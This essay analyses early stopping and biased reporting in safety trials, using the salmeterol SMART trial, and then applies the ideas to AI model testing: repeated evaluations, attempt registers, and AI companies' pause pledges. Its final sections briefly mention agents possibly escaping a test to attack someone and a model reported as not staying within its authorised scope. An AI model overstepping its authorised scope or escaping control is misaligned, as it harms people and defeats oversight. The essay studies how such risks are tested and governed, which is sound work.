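For the safeguard trial, the regulator or an outside statistician should set the sceptical prior from the record of earlier safeguards, and the company could propose the enthusiastic prior. Both should be public before the first interim analysis. New evidence from another trial may justify updating them, but nobody who has seen how the harmful outcomes are split between the arms should decide how much weight that evidence gets.

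### The salmeterol trial

Salmeterol is an inhaled drug that keeps the airways open in people with asthma. The FDA approved it in 1994 and later received reports of asthma deaths among its users. Asthma itself can be fatal, so individual reports could not show whether salmeterol had caused a death. In 1996 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began the Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial (SMART), in which patients added either salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks.

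*The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2019; first published in *Chest* in 2006) reports the results of a trial whose main outcome was either death from a respiratory cause or a respiratory emergency that required a breathing tube and ventilator. The planners needed about 238 such events to rule out a 40% increase, and expected to get them from 30,000 patients. When events proved half as common as expected, the planners doubled the enrollment target to 60,000.

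The one planned interim analysis, in 2002, covered 25,858 patients. The trial could stop for harm on either the main outcome or asthma deaths, judged by 99% confidence intervals. The results did not meet the criteria, but GSK ended the trial anyway.

Accounts of why GSK stopped the trial differ in emphasis. According to the FDA (2003), GSK stopped mostly because enrolment was difficult and even a full trial would probably not give a clear result. Nelson and colleagues cite enrolment and early findings in African American patients. GSK told doctors in its *2003 Safety Alert* (2003) that continuing would probably not answer the questions about subgroups, and that the monitoring board agreed with stopping. Lurie and Wolfe (2005), in *Misleading data Analyses in Salmeterol (Serevent) Study*, add that the board had offered GSK a choice between raising the target by at least 10,000 patients and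 stopping and publishing the findings as quickly as possible.

The final data covered 26,355 patients and included eight cases that the researchers found later through a national death index.

| Outcome within 28 weeks | Salmeterol | Placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory death or life-threatening event | 50 | 36 | 1.40 (0.91 to 2.14) |
| Asthma death | 13 | 3 | 4.37 (1.25 to 15.34) |
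| Respiratory death or life-threatening event, African American patients | 20 | 5 | 4.10 (1.54 to 10.90) |
| The same, white patients | 29 | 28 | 1.05 (0.62 to 1.76) |

The trial ended with 86 of its 238 planned main events (36%), although it had enrolled 44% of its planned patients. The increase in asthma deaths was not statistically significant at the interim analysis, but it was significant at the 5% level in the final data. The exact two-sided p-value for a 13-to-3 split is 0.021, which would still have missed the trial's 1% standard but would have met the rotavirus trial's more lenient one.

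With 16 deaths, a few judgements about individual patients can greatly affect the result. A committee that did not know who had received salmeterol decided which deaths were due to asthma, and its decisions sometimes differed from the official record. Among the 13 deaths in the salmeterol group, the recorded causes included congestive heart failure and atherosclerotic heart disease. If the committee had excluded two of the 13, the p-value would have been 0.057. All three of the paper's authors from outside GSK sat on this committee and had financial ties to the company. Blinding made it hard for them to favour either group, but a committee without such ties would have been easier to trust.

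The subgroup results deserve more caution than the overall count of deaths. The researchers examined race and use of inhaled steroids after the interim analysis, and they could have divided the patients in several ways. African American participants also had more severe asthma at the start and used steroids less. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not separate these explanations from a biological difference.

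### Twenty-eight weeks or twelve months?

The parties disagreed most fiercely about which deaths to count. Investigators could report serious events that occurred in the six months after the 28 weeks of treatment. Lurie and Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, write that GSK had already seen the interim results when it finalised a statistical appendix allowing these events into the data. The company then sent the FDA only the larger dataset, without saying that it included the later events. The FDA assumed it had the 28-week data and learned otherwise in April 2004, after asking.

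Adding the six months brought the asthma deaths to 15 with salmeterol and 6 with placebo. The risk ratio fell to 2.50, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 6.44, so the increase was no longer statistically significant. Nelson and colleagues say the longer analysis was planned. They explain that there were no strict procedures for returning inhalers, so patients might have kept using them. Lurie and Wolfe call the longer analysis a significant deviation from the original protocol.

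The FDA was right to prefer the 28-week data. Most patients had probably stopped the study drug by then, so later deaths unrelated to treatment would dilute any difference between the groups. The longer follow-up could still have been a useful secondary analysis. Nelson and colleagues describe its results as similar to the main ones, but this understates the difference, because the risk ratio for asthma deaths was more than 40% lower in the longer follow-up.

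A sceptical prior narrows the dispute. Suppose a sceptic had given a 5% chance that salmeterol at least tripled asthma deaths, the increase the trial was meant to rule out. By a rough calculation from the published counts, this sceptic would be about 98% sure that the drug increased asthma deaths after seeing the 28-week data, and about 95% sure after seeing the longer data. Either result is worrying enough to justify a warning, although only the 28-week result passes the usual significance test.

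Ending a safety trial early can help the company whose product is under suspicion, because an unfinished trial is less likely to prove harm. GSK stopped its salmeterol trial early and told a medical conference in 2003 that the interim analysis was inconclusive, but this does not show that it stopped the trial to protect its product. After six years, the trial had enrolled fewer than half of the patients it needed. Patients in the trial also had an interest in stopping. If the observed death rates were correct, enrolling the remaining 34,000 or so would have led to about 13 more asthma deaths in the salmeterol group than in the placebo group.

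Future patients got a warning, but an important question remained about whether drugs of this class were safe when taken with inhaled steroids. The FDA added its most prominent type of warning to salmeterol's label in August 2003. Two years later its advisers voted unanimously to keep the drug on the market, as Managed Healthcare Executive reported. In 2011 the FDA required companies to run new trials. Four of these, with 41,297 patients according to Pharmacy Times, found no significant increase in serious asthma outcomes from the combination compared with steroids alone. The FDA (2017) then removed the warning about asthma deaths from the combined products, almost 15 years after SMART ended.

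### Repeating a test until it passes

A company that dislikes a result may also run the test again. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 responses, and it passes a test if 500 prompts produce none. Its chance of passing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. If the company can try three times with fresh prompts and publish one pass, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.61)³ = 94%.

The model hasn't improved between attempts. The company could get the same advantage by hiring three evaluators and publishing only the most favourable report.

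Suppose a reader wants to know whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or an acceptable 1 in 10,000. A single published pass multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.64, which is mildly reassuring. But if the model failed twice before it passed, the full record multiplies those odds by about 42. A reader who sees only the pass would then take the result as evidence against the higher rate, when the full record is evidence for it.

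A register of attempts would prevent a company from repeating a test until its model passes and reporting only the pass. Before each test, the company would record the model version, the number and source of the prompts, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed. An outside body would keep the register and publish every result, and an attempt with no reported result would count as a failure.

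Registration alone doesn't stop an unsafe model from passing, so the pass mark must also account for the number of attempts. If the company registers three attempts of 500 prompts and all 1,500 must be clean, the unsafe model passes 22% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 1,000 prompts per attempt. If one clean attempt out of three is enough to pass, the same 5% takes about 4,080 prompts per attempt.

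The company could still run the test privately and register an attempt only when it expects to pass. If the evaluator supplies fresh prompts from the same population each time, private runs don't improve an unchanged model's chance of passing, which remains 61% for a single 500-prompt attempt. If the prompts stay the same, the company can train the model on them, and the registered result is then little guide to how the model handles other prompts. A register therefore works best when someone outside the company controls the test set.

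### Promises to stop, under pressure

A rule written in advance is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the aim as avoiding a slowdown. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

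The case for such a condition is that a pause may prevent little harm if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. The pausing company would lose its position, and a less careful one might take the lead. But every company can reason this way about the others, and then none pauses. The condition also makes the pledge weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

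The argument about rivals also applies much better to some harms than to others. Withholding a model that could help criminals may change little if they would otherwise use a competitor's model. But if a company's own agents might escape from a test and attack someone, pausing prevents that attack whatever competitors do. A company could reasonably make the first kind of pause conditional on what its rivals do and the second unconditional.

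OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026 despite competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so delays could be costly. But OpenAI wrote that it set higher safety standards for its largest training runs while they were on hold. The standards for restarting were therefore at least partly new, and outsiders could not have checked them against a rule written before the incident.

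Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a planned release is better evidence of restraint than a pledge. It is weaker evidence that a stopping rule worked, because the reported reason includes no failure rate, number of tests or limit set in advance. If a revised version passes, nobody outside the company could tell without those figures whether the model had improved or had passed on a later attempt by luck.
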